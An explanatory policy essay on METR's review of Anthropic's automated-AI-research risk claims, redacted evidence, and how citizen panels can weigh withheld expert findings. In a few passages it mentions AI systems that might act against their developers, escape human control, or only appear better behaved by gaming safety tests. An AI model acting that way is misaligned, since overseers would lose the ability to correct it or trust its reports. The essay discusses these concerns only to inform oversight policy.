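In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR reviewed the report and in May agreed with its conclusion, but found that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had that evidence.

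One weakness was a survey of how staff used the model, which covered 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If one in ten of a company's researchers thought a model could do their job, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them 19% of the time (0.9 to the power of 16). METR also objected to how Anthropic framed the questions and to the coarse choice of answers. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

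The more serious criticism was that Anthropic had considered only what would happen if AI automated research fully. METR warned that AI might speed research up substantially well before that, and that this could be dangerous too. By November, METR estimated that such a speedup was already happening, with AI causing most of a doubling in speed without doing the most important work by itself.

METR accepted the low-risk conclusion in May because of evidence that appeared after the report. METR's own tests had shown that the model could not do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. The lack of public reports counts as evidence because many outsiders had used Opus 4.6 for months and would probably have noticed such automation. It would not be evidence about a model that only the company's employees can use.

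The review seems to have done some good. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and published both its original review and an updated one so readers can see what changed. A non-expert who had read only the verdicts would have seen that the company and its reviewer agreed completely, but missed that the company could not yet show its model was safe in this respect.

### Most of the best evidence

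Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A table in the November assessment shows the kinds of material that are missing, including important intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

Of METR's two main findings, readers can better assess the one about the speed of progress, because METR published the benchmark trend and several alternative analyses of it. They have much less to go on about the cause, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for thinking that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration. The cause matters most for rules on automated AI research, because if hiring were the main cause, limiting AI's role in research would do little to slow progress.

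Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In its October announcement, Anthropic also defended secrecy more generally, saying that some information would be useful to malicious actors.

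Even people who don't care about Anthropic's profits should give some weight to the argument about other developers. Someone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should not want to publish information that would speed it up. Rivals could use an estimate of how much a company has gained from better algorithms to judge how much there is to gain, and a list of bottlenecks to decide where to look. Security is also a fair concern, because every organisation that holds a company's secrets is another place from which someone can steal them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they got nothing sensitive.

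But the same explanation would apply to almost anything about how research works, and Anthropic both made the claim and judged it. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and nobody outside can tell whether a wish to impress investors influenced a particular redaction. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. When it reviewed the February risk report, it did not examine whether Anthropic had been right to leave out non-public evidence, so no independent person ruled on the secrecy in either case.

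Companies sometimes allow evaluators to publish with little redaction. Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies held back nothing important to the conclusions. The most likely reason for the lighter redaction is that a company can let an evaluator describe an agent's misbehaviour without revealing much about how to build a better agent. Evidence about the speed of research, however, largely reveals how to speed it up, so automated AI research may be the hardest area in which to get a company to publish its reasons.

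Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the report but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Reactions to the report varied with what people already believed. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the estimate, but was surprised that others were, including METR. If METR's staff really did initially expect little acceleration, their conclusion is somewhat more credible because they can't have gone looking for it, but this doesn't tell readers why they changed their minds.

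### Why a trusted verdict is not enough

Six weeks before METR reported, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) made the general case against relying on verdicts. Cotra was expressing a personal view, not METR's. In September 2026 people were discussing how outside groups could verify companies' promises to slow down or audit their compliance with safety policies. Cotra thought these were valuable jobs for outsiders but worried that the discussion was "putting the cart before the horse".

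An auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way to test it. A financial auditor has a company's accounts and the rules for preparing them. AI companies make no comparable standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model better behaved or only better at the tests. Cotra thinks evaluators cannot confidently put an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

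In that situation, an evaluator who reports "low risk" is giving an expert opinion, and two equally competent evaluators could disagree. Cotra concludes that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Researchers need to see the evidence, argue over what it means and learn which kinds are reliable.

METR's assessment supports this argument in two ways. First, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. One trusted person can read clear evidence and report it with little loss, but when evidence is ambiguous, the few people who see it may overlook an interpretation that would have occurred to someone else. Second, outsiders can use the workings METR did publish. Anyone can now ask why the estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers'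 models are included, and a better answer might change the conclusion.

A company could release redacted evidence after a delay, once its competitors had probably caught up, so that the release helped them less. At the current pace a year might be long enough, but by then the evidence would be too old to guide a decision about a pause. Outsiders could still use it to check whether METR had judged correctly and decide how far to trust its next verdict. For decisions that can't wait, a second evaluator could read the same files without knowing the first one's conclusion. If the two disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence could be read in more than one way, even without seeing it.

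## Briefing a panel when evidence is withheld

Even when two evaluators agree about a company's secret evidence, a panel of non-experts gets only a verdict it can't check. The panel can still accept some parts of that verdict and not others. A careful briefer can tell members which claims anyone could verify, which depend on evidence few people have seen, and whether the difference matters for their decision.

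### The procedure

1. State the decision first, with the options and the point at which the preferred option would change.
2. List the factual claims that bear on the decision, and give each one's source and how confident that source is.
3. Mark the claims that rest on redacted material.
4. Have experts who disagree answer the same written questions, including what the best evidence against their own view is.
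5. Let the panel send questions to someone with access to the full evidence, who replies "yes", "no", "unknown" or "cannot say".
6. Before the vote, record what new information would change the decision.

The claims need precise wording, because even a well-supported claim can mislead people who misunderstand what it measures. Anthropic (2026) had to clarify its Responsible Scaling Policy in April because readers could have taken a doubled rate of progress to mean that researchers were twice as productive, when it meant that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast.

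Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Even if that is right, overall progress may have sped up much less. Kwa also warned that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but nobody else had. A briefing that cites the figure should include these warnings next to it.

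The briefing should also put the acceleration factor in everyday terms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) explained a threefold acceleration as a year's progress at the earlier pace every four months. By the same reasoning, a factor of 2 means a year's progress every six months, and a factor of 1.3 means a year's progress in just over nine months.

For METR's assessment of Anthropic, part of the list of claims might look like this.

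| Claim | Confidence | Source | Does it rest on redacted material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025 on well-specified tasks | Most of the team thought so, but 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them | METR | Partly; the benchmark trend is public |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | Substantially uncertain | METR | Mostly |
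| No bottleneck would prevent further acceleration | METR saw none, which doesn't rule one out | METR, according to Mowshowitz | Yes; Anthropic redacted the analysis |
| Anthropic's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold | Plausible | METR | Partly |
| Coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output | One researcher's view, which colleagues dispute | Kwa | No |

METR has shown how to describe withheld evidence without revealing it. In its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR listed the private material it had considered. This included an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for acceleration, the questions in the staff survey, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public text. A panel that reads such a list can at least ask sensible questions about what it hasn't seen.

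### Questions for someone with access

An embedded evaluator should answer the panel's questions, because an employee has more reason to protect the company. "Unknown" should mean that nobody with access knows the answer, and "cannot say" should mean that the answer is known but secret.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) offers a partial precedent for short, structured replies. It describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered during METR's evaluation of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities were not misleading. The precedent is only partial because METR is an expert and could recognise an evasive reply more easily than a panel could.

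For the acceleration estimate, a panel might ask:

- Do most of the redacted measures agree with the public benchmark trend?
- Did any important redacted measure suggest a factor below 1.5?
- Did anyone on the team think that the published range was too narrow?
- Would the conclusion stand without the staff's estimates of their own speed?

Short answers can still reveal secrets. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between about a million possibilities (2 to the power of 20), so a panel could work out an exact figure by asking whether it is above 1.5, then above 1.7, and so on. The organisers can prevent this by allowing such questions only about the values at which the decision would change.

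If the evaluator says "cannot say" only when the true answer is embarrassing, the panel can infer that the answer is embarrassing. The evaluator and the company should therefore agree beforehand which topics are off limits, whatever the answers turn out to be.

### Choosing between experts

A panel still has to decide whom to believe when experts disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) argues that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can have grounds for thinking that one expert has better reasons than another. These grounds can come from the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and from agreement by other experts. Goldman was replying to another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind.

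All five are harder to use when most of the experts have worked for AI companies or taken their money.

A novice can sometimes follow an argument directly, by checking its premises and whether the conclusion follows. More often the premises are too technical, but the novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too.

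Secrecy undermines this method, because nobody can rebut evidence they have not seen. A company's witness could appear to win every exchange by citing internal results. The panel should judge the debate only on evidence both sides could examine, and treat an unanswered claim about secret evidence as untested.

Agreement between experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Let H be a claim, such as "the factor is above 2", and let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it. Goldman shows that hearing from both multiplies the odds on H by

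[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The second bracket equals 1 if Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong. Suppose a panel initially gives H a 50% probability, and METR gives the right verdict 80% of the time. METR's verdict that H is true raises the probability to 80%. If an equally reliable evaluator independently reaches the same verdict, the probability rises to 94%. If fifty commentators read METR's report and repeat its verdict, the probability stays at 80%.

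Much of the apparent agreement about Anthropic's acceleration comes from sources that aren't independent. Brinsa's article took its figure of about 2 from METR, so it adds no evidence that the figure is right. Mowshowitz is slightly more independent, having already expected something similar.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees with Goldman that counting experts is often a bad idea, but says that an opinion that depends on someone else's can sometimes add something. He has a point, because people can choose well or badly whom to follow. If several good judges of evidence rely on METR and not on a rival, that is some evidence that METR is reliable, even though none of them has seen the redacted files.

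Credentials count in Goldman's account because they show that other experts have approved someone's training or work. The best credential for judging automated AI research is recent experience of building a frontier model, but hardly anyone can get that outside the companies, so it also signals a possible conflict of interest. Someone who left a company two years ago may have fewer ties, but has not seen how today's agents work. A panel should hear from people with recent experience and from people who left earlier.

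Goldman's evidence on interests comes from a study of published research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of papers funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies might sponsor research mainly on their more promising drugs. But the gap is large enough that a panel should always ask who funded the research.

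Asking whether a witness has ties to an AI company may not separate the witnesses, because nearly all of them have some tie. Even METR, which accepts no payment for its work, uses the companies' models for free. It helps to ask which way a tie might bias the testimony. An employee with shares who testifies that the company's monitoring is poor is speaking against their own financial interest. Testimony about how fast AI research is progressing is harder to interpret, because regulators and investors give a company opposite incentives.

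Goldman also points out that a whole field can share a bias, which makes agreement within it less reassuring. Organisers can reduce this problem by calling witnesses from other fields. A statistician with no connection to AI companies can judge whether 16 people are enough for a survey, even if they can't judge whether an agent's experiment was a good idea.

Track records may be the best guide to which experts to trust. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Only an expert can make it now, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day. Conflicts of interest distort track records less than other cues, because a dated forecast turns out right or wrong regardless of who paid the forecaster.

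Good records are scarce, however, and a single forecast reveals little. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6%. If powerful AI has not arrived by then, the result will favour a forecaster who gave 6% over one who gave 50% by a factor of only 1.9 (0.94 divided by 0.5). A panel would want to see many such forecasts.

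Some outcomes also stay hidden. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate suggests this was too low, but 1.3 is within the range METR found unsurprising, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence that would settle whether his forecast was too low.

People who forecast the near future accurately may not be better at judging long-term risk. *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* (Teige, 2026) discusses a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which both AI experts and proven forecasters underestimated AI progress. Participants' accuracy on the few short-term questions that had been resolved had no statistically significant link with their estimates of long-term existential risk. A panel should therefore give track records more weight when judging how fast research is going than how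 dangerous the result will be.

Using these cues well takes some expertise. For example, to tell whether two witnesses are independent, panel members need to know what each has read. Goldman notes that a juror cannot look up an expert's record. A panel's organisers can do this for its members and give them a page on each witness that lists past employers, shareholdings, funding, dated forecasts, the main evidence behind the witness's view, and whether the witness has seen the redacted material.

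### One estimate, three rules

Suppose a panel learns that a company's acceleration factor is about 2, that it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that the company has redacted key evidence. METR could tell the public roughly this much about Anthropic after combining a benchmark trend with internal evidence. The panel is considering a limit on automated research that would apply above a factor of 1.2, 2 or 4.

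How much the missing evidence matters depends on which level the panel chooses. The ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, are about equally far from 2 in proportional terms, so a lognormal distribution centred on 2 fits them well. METR did not attach a probability to the range. If we assume for illustration that it covers 80% of the probability, the factor has a 94% chance of exceeding 1.2, a 50% chance of exceeding 2, and a 2% chance of exceeding 4.

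Suppose the panel considers a needless limit and a missed danger equally bad, so it imposes a limit if the chance of danger is above 50%. Someone who has read the redacted evidence then offers a verdict that is right nine times out of ten.

| The limit applies above | Chance that the factor is above this level | Chance after a verdict that it is below | Chance after a verdict that it is above | Could the verdict change the decision? |
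|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 94% | 64% | 99% | No, the panel acts anyway |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 90% | Yes |
| 4 | 2% | less than 1% | 13% | No, the panel waits anyway |

For the rule at 2, any verdict more reliable than a coin toss would help. The real evidence is probably much less conclusive than the evidence in the table, because METR read it and still thought both 1.3 and 3 were plausible. Publishing all of it might leave the panel close to 50%. The secrecy would matter more if the rule counted only acceleration caused by AI, because Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for thinking AI was responsible.

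The result also depends on the two errors being equally bad. If missing a factor above 4 would be at least seven times as bad as a needless limit, a 13% chance would justify acting, and the verdict would matter for that rule too.

A rule that takes effect at a 1.2-times speed-up would be a decision to act now. Panel members should vote on it as one, and they would need little secret evidence to do so. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

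Choosing a factor of 4 means waiting, but someone has to be ready to measure the factor quickly, because progress that used to take a year would take three months. An assessment as long as METR's, which took just over 11 weeks, would span about ten months of progress at the old rate.

### Who has to prove the case

If the estimate is right at the threshold, the panel has to decide what to assume when nobody can prove whether the threshold has been crossed. It could treat the threshold as crossed unless an evaluator with access to the evidence finds otherwise, or as not crossed until an evaluator finds that it has been.

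Who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2, the evaluator's uncertainty is as wide as in the example, and the panel requires 90% confidence. If the company has to show that it is below 2, the evaluator's central estimate would have to be about 1.3 or lower. If supporters of a limit have to show that the company is above 2, the estimate would have to be about 3 or higher. Anthropic, at about 2, would face the limit if the burden were on the company and avoid it if the burden were on the limit's supporters.

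The panel can choose by comparing the costs of the errors. A needless limit costs A, and a missed crossing costs M. By the same reasoning as for the C/L threshold, the panel should treat the level as crossed if the probability is above

A / (A + M)

If the panel considers a miss four times as bad as a needless limit, a 20% probability that a limit is needed is enough to justify one; if it considers a needless limit four times as bad, it should wait for 80%. At 50%, it should avoid whichever error it considers worse. Non-experts are as entitled as anyone in the company to judge how bad each error would be.

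The harm from a wrong decision depends on what the rule requires. If it requires extra monitoring and access for evaluators, triggering it needlessly wastes some staff time and money, while failing to trigger it when needed could leave accelerated research without enough supervision. The company should therefore have to prove that it is below the threshold. If the rule requires a pause, triggering it needlessly could delay useful research and let less careful developers catch up. Panel members who consider those harms serious could demand stronger evidence before a pause. A panel could also use both rules, increasing monitoring unless an evaluator rules out a factor above 2, and requiring a pause only if an evaluator finds that a factor above 2 is more likely than not.

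Anthropic has already done something similar with its own safety rules. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research that would have required a written case on the risks of misaligned models. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. This was a sensible and undemanding precaution, but it is a weaker precedent for a pause, which would burden a company far more.

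The consequences of crossing Anthropic's threshold may also be mild. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the February version of the policy, a company that reached the automated-research threshold would pursue the relevant safety goals on its public list. If nothing more follows, triggering the threshold needlessly does little harm, but the company also gives up little by admitting that it has crossed it.

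Putting the burden on the company also gives it a reason to give evaluators access, because secrecy would no longer help it avoid a limit. But this arrangement puts pressure on the evaluator, who depends on the company for that access and whose verdict would be worth a great deal of money. The evaluator must be free to answer "unknown", and that answer should leave the limit in place. A clearance should expire after a few months, since the company will soon be using newer models.

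In a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a company's threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. A rule that presumes a threshold has been crossed will sometimes be wrong, which will create more of these situations. When a panel adopts such a rule, it should state how many needless triggers it expects and how many it will accept.

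### How a briefing can fail

Members can watch for several failures themselves.

| Failure | Signs | What the panel can do |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided witnesses | They have similar employers or funders; none can give a fair account of the opposing view | Choose some of the witnesses itself; ask each one what the other side gets right |
| False precision | A figure has no range, baseline or sample size; members argue over 1.9 and 2 | Ask how someone produced the figure and what other methods gave |
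| Secrecy used to end debate | A witness refuses questions whose answers would not help a rival, or says members would agree if they knew more | Ask for a reason that it can publish; list the unanswered questions in its report |
| Recommendations that repeat the briefing | They use the briefing's phrases and order; they include no option that the organisers didn't supply | Draft its own options before reading the organisers' list |

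News summaries can make experts' findings look more precise than they were. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It leaves out METR's range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Summaries have to be short, but panel members may have read nothing else.

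Surveys inside companies produce the same problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to Anthropic's poll of its research staff by asking exactly what the company asked them and how long they spent answering. Any panel member could ask these questions. Redwood Research also wanted Anthropic to say so if it thought the poll was a quick, low-effort exercise.

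Redwood Research also asked Anthropic to state its own view precisely and explain it, even if some of the evidence was hard to convey or had to be redacted. A panel could usefully ask the same of any witness who cites secrecy. A company may have good reason to withhold a measurement, but it can nearly always say what it believes, how confident it is and what kind of evidence persuaded it.

It is hard to tell whether a panel has merely repeated its briefing, because members may agree with a good briefing for good reasons. Before the panel meets, the organisers could write down the recommendations they expect and seal them. If the panel's recommendations match almost exactly, someone should check whether members considered any serious alternative and why they rejected it.

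### Parallel panels

A stronger check is to give separate panels different briefings and see whether they reach different decisions. Organisers should assign people to panels at random, so that, apart from the briefing, the panels differ only by chance. Every briefing must be accurate. For example, one could start with METR's central estimate and another with its range, or supporters and opponents of a limit could each write one.

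When evidence is secret, the most useful comparison would be between a panel given METR's published data with its verdict and a panel given only the data. If both choose the same rule, the decision doesn't depend much on trusting METR. If only the panel with the verdict wants a limit, it should state in its recommendation that it relied on METR's judgement of evidence the public can't see.

Small panels can detect only large effects. If opinion is evenly split, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two panels of n people each is

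1.96 × √(0.5/n)

This margin is 22 percentage points for two panels of 40 and 9 points for two groups of 250. The true margin is wider because participants influence one another when they talk. In discussion groups of ten, even a modest correlation of 0.05 between members' opinions would widen the 9 points to about 11. One persuasive speaker could also make two panels of 40 diverge, so organisers using small panels need at least two for each briefing. A deliberative poll with 50 small groups would be better, since half the groups could receive each version.

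The evidence on how much briefings shift results is indirect. Fishkin and colleagues observed that people barely change their opinions after receiving information alone, which suggests that a briefing may work mainly through the discussion it starts. A study that compared briefings only up to the point when members finished reading could therefore miss most of their effect. The repeated surveys in South Korea's poll on nuclear reactors help show when opinions changed, but a single panel cannot show what a different briefing would have done.

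Parallel panels would cost more and need more people. They are most worthwhile for a rule like the one at 2, where a small change in members' beliefs could reverse the decision. For the rules at 1.2 and 4, organisers could probably spend the money better on finding independent witnesses.

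## Giving a panel's decision effect

Even a well-briefed panel needs someone with power to act on its recommendations. That is more likely if the sponsor settles five things before the first meeting: what the panel may decide, who receives its recommendations, when the recipient must reply, who can enforce the result, and when everyone will check what happened. Cambridge's review board had most of these in place in 1976. It had one question to answer, a city council waiting for the answer, and a health commissioner who could enforce the resulting rules. The moratorium also gave Harvard a reason to want a prompt decision.

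### A promise without guarantees

In 2019, after protests over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron set up the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, had to find fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. The members met from October 2019 to June 2020, and lawyers helped them put their ideas into legal form.

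The convention turned a distant target into concrete measures, which Xiyue praises, but it had little control over what happened to them. Macron accepted 146 of its 149 proposals, rejecting three that included a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends. Ministers and legislators then rewrote many of the rest. For example, members had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. The convention had also asked for a moratorium on 5G mobile networks pending an assessment of their effects on health and the climate, but the government auctioned the frequencies in autumn 2020.

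People still disagree about how much of the convention's work became policy. The government counted more than 100 proposals carried out wholly or partly, while the environmental news site Reporterre found that only about a tenth survived unchanged. Both counts could be right, because a proposal adopted in changed form, such as the rule on flights, is included in the first but not the second. The convention's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its use of their proposals.

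Macron had promised more than a president can deliver, since parliament was free to change or reject anything he sent it. He promised a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but it never took place because the two houses could not agree on the wording. He also hadn't said who would judge whether a rewritten proposal was still the convention's. A panel on automated AI research could avoid that dispute by agreeing with its sponsor beforehand on what counts as acceptance, and then judging for itself which proposals meet that standard.

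### A council that stays

The German-speaking region of East Belgium, which has nearly 80,000 people and its own parliament, made firmer arrangements in 2019 by setting up a permanent citizens' council. The council's 24 members choose topics for separate citizens' assemblies and track what happens to the assemblies' recommendations. They are drawn by lot from people who have already served on an assembly. They serve for 18 months, and a third of the seats change every six months.

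Legislators and the responsible minister have to discuss each assembly's recommendations with its members in public and give reasons for rejecting any. They meet again later to review progress. The recommendations are not binding, but a minister can't quietly drop one, because the council will still be there to ask about it.

The region is an easy place to test a duty to reply. Its parliament deals with matters such as schools and care homes, and its politicians probably meet assembly members in the street. A national government under pressure from AI companies might reject every recommendation, give its reasons and suffer no consequences. A duty to reply therefore works best for process rules, such as what companies must report, where a refusal is hard to justify. A pause would also require someone with legal power over the companies.

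### How quickly a decision ages

Members of the Swiss assembly on AI wrote in EPFL's report that the technology was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". The size of the problem is easy to calculate. If a capability measure doubles every d months, then over a process that lasts T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the measure grows 2^2.5, or about 5.7-fold, during a nine-month process.

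| Process | Months | Growth in the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling an existing panel at six weeks' notice | 1.5 | 1.3-fold |
| A three-month briefing | 3 | 1.8-fold |
| A nine-month process | 9 | 5.7-fold |
| The French convention, from first session to law | 22.5 | 76-fold |
| A two-year term on a standing council | 24 | 102-fold |

The last row fits the council of 100 Americans proposed in Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI*. Its members would choose among written sets of principles for AI models, serving for two years after a three-month briefing. At the current rate of change, most of what they had learned about the models' abilities would be out of date within months, so they would need regular short updates.

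A panel's factual assumptions will go out of date over nine months, and a recommendation that names a capability level may arrive after AI has passed it. Suppose a panel wants a safeguard in place before models can do tasks that take people 100 hours. Public models are at about 27 hours and would reach 100 in just under seven months, so a nine-month process that began today would finish about two months too late. The panel's view of acceptable risk may hardly change in that time, though, and a 5.7-fold rise in the measure doesn't make AI 5.7 times as dangerous.

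A trigger rule takes the deliberation out of the delay. What remains is the time needed to measure, notify the company and enforce. If a safeguard has to be working by level X and that takes T months, the trigger should be at

X / 2^(T/d)

With a three-month delay, the trigger for the 100-hour safeguard is 56 hours. If the doubling time fell to 2.5 months, the trigger would have to be about 44 hours. A panel that is unsure of the doubling time should set the trigger lower or require more frequent measurements.

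We can use the same formula to estimate how long a decision should last. A panel that tolerates its assumptions being wrong by a factor of k should meet again after d × log₂(k) months, which is 3.6 months for a factor of two and 7.2 months for a factor of four. No government could recruit and brief a new assembly that often, which is the main argument for a standing panel. If a third of the members change every six months, as in East Belgium, most already know the subject when the panel meets and could spend a recall weekend on what has changed.

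*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that panels chosen by lot can keep up with technology because they can reconvene quickly. But gathering new evidence takes longer than reconvening a panel, and METR's assessment of Anthropic alone took 11 weeks. Reconvening will be of little use unless measurement continues between meetings.

Taiwan has shown that a new panel can work quickly if the government is ready to act. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, sought a response to fraudulent adverts that used AI-made likenesses of celebrities. In Tang's account, officials sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and chose 447 volunteers by lot. The volunteers deliberated in 44 online rooms, and software combined their proposals the same day. One proposal was to make platforms liable for losses from such adverts, and 85% of the participants supported the final measures. Parliament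 then passed a law with support from several parties. Tang ran the poll and so is not a neutral source on its success, and fraud is an easy subject because it is familiar and almost nobody defends it. Still, the speed came largely from asking a narrow question on behalf of a government that wanted the answer.

Emergency limits and fixed thresholds should also have expiry dates, because a limit that made sense for one generation of models may be pointless or too weak for the next. The rule has to specify what happens on that date. If the limit lapses, a company can escape it by delaying the review. If it continues until someone repeals it, a mistaken limit could last for years. One compromise is to extend the limit once, for a few months, and require a public vote after that.

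### Why one benchmark is not enough

A rule tied to a single benchmark goes out of date even faster than one tied to a date, partly because scores can't exceed 100%. If a model's error rate on a 200-question test halves with each new version, its score might go from 80% to 90%, 95%, 97.5% and then 98.75%. The last step halves the error rate, as the first did, but raises the score by only 1.25 percentage points. The margin of error on a score of 97.5% is about two points, so the test can hardly detect the improvement. A rule that applies above 99% might never take effect, however capable the models become.

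Developers also adapt to rules, as Kaplan warned about limits on pretraining loss. As training becomes more efficient, capable models fall below any threshold based on computing power.

A panel should write down the ability it is worried about, such as running a research project for a month without help, and leave the choice of tests to an independent body. That body could require two of three different measures to agree before a limit applies. Before replacing a test, it should run the old and new ones on the same models, so that nobody can loosen a limit by changing the scale. This gives the body considerable discretion, which is another reason for the panel to meet regularly and ask what the body has changed.

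### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

Companies could adopt such rules themselves, as Anthropic did in 2023, when its first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally and kept only a narrower commitment to delay if Anthropic was leading the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and relied more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

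Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Tests had also been too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and a single company might be unable to meet some of the strictest security requirements without their help.

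These are serious reasons, and a company that openly changes an unworkable policy behaves better than one that keeps it but ignores it. But competition and ambiguous tests were foreseeable in 2023. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when a company that can rewrite its promise will be most tempted to do so. Outsiders who had relied on the commitment could not vote on the change or enforce the old version.

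A panel can ask for promises that are harder to withdraw. A company could agree to give several months' notice before weakening a commitment, or deposit money that it would lose if it broke the commitment. Tang recommends similar measures for AI systems in general, with real deadlines, funds held in escrow and named people responsible. A government could go further and make the commitment a condition of a licence. None of these measures would answer Anthropic's main objection, which was about what its competitors would do.

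### A witness that rivals can trust

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang address that objection in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They propose a citizens' assembly that would help set the pace of frontier AI, represent humanity's diversity, and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They describe two races, one inside the other. American companies resist binding limits because China might win, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage.

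Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. All of them prefer the stag, and a hunter takes the hare only out of fear that someone else will.

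Suppose a developer gets a payoff of 4 if everyone slows down, 3 if it races, and 0 if it slows down while anyone else races. If q is the chance that all the others slow down, it should slow down too when 4q is greater than 3, meaning q is above 75%. With one rival, it only needs to be more than 75% confident in that rival. With five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of slowing down, q is only 59% (0.9 to the power of 5), so the developer should race even though it trusts each rival fairly well.

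Stag hunts are resolved by assurance, which Landemore and Tang say requires verification and a witness who is credible to all sides. Evaluators inside the companies can supply some of the verification. But the companies invite them and write the thresholds they judge against, so rival companies have little reason to rely on them, and rival governments have even less. An assembly drawn from the whole world would have no shares to protect or country to favour. If it heard the inspectors' evidence and announced that everyone was keeping to the agreed pace, more people might believe it.

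The assembly would still depend entirely on the inspectors. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is keeping an agreement, then hears that inspectors found no violation. If inspectors would catch cheating half the time, the government's confidence rises to 67%, which is not enough in the example. Inspectors would have to catch cheating two-thirds of the time to raise it to 75%. A trusted assembly can get people to believe the inspectors' report, but it can't improve a weak inspection. Both governments would also have to let inspectors into data centres that they regard as strategic assets.

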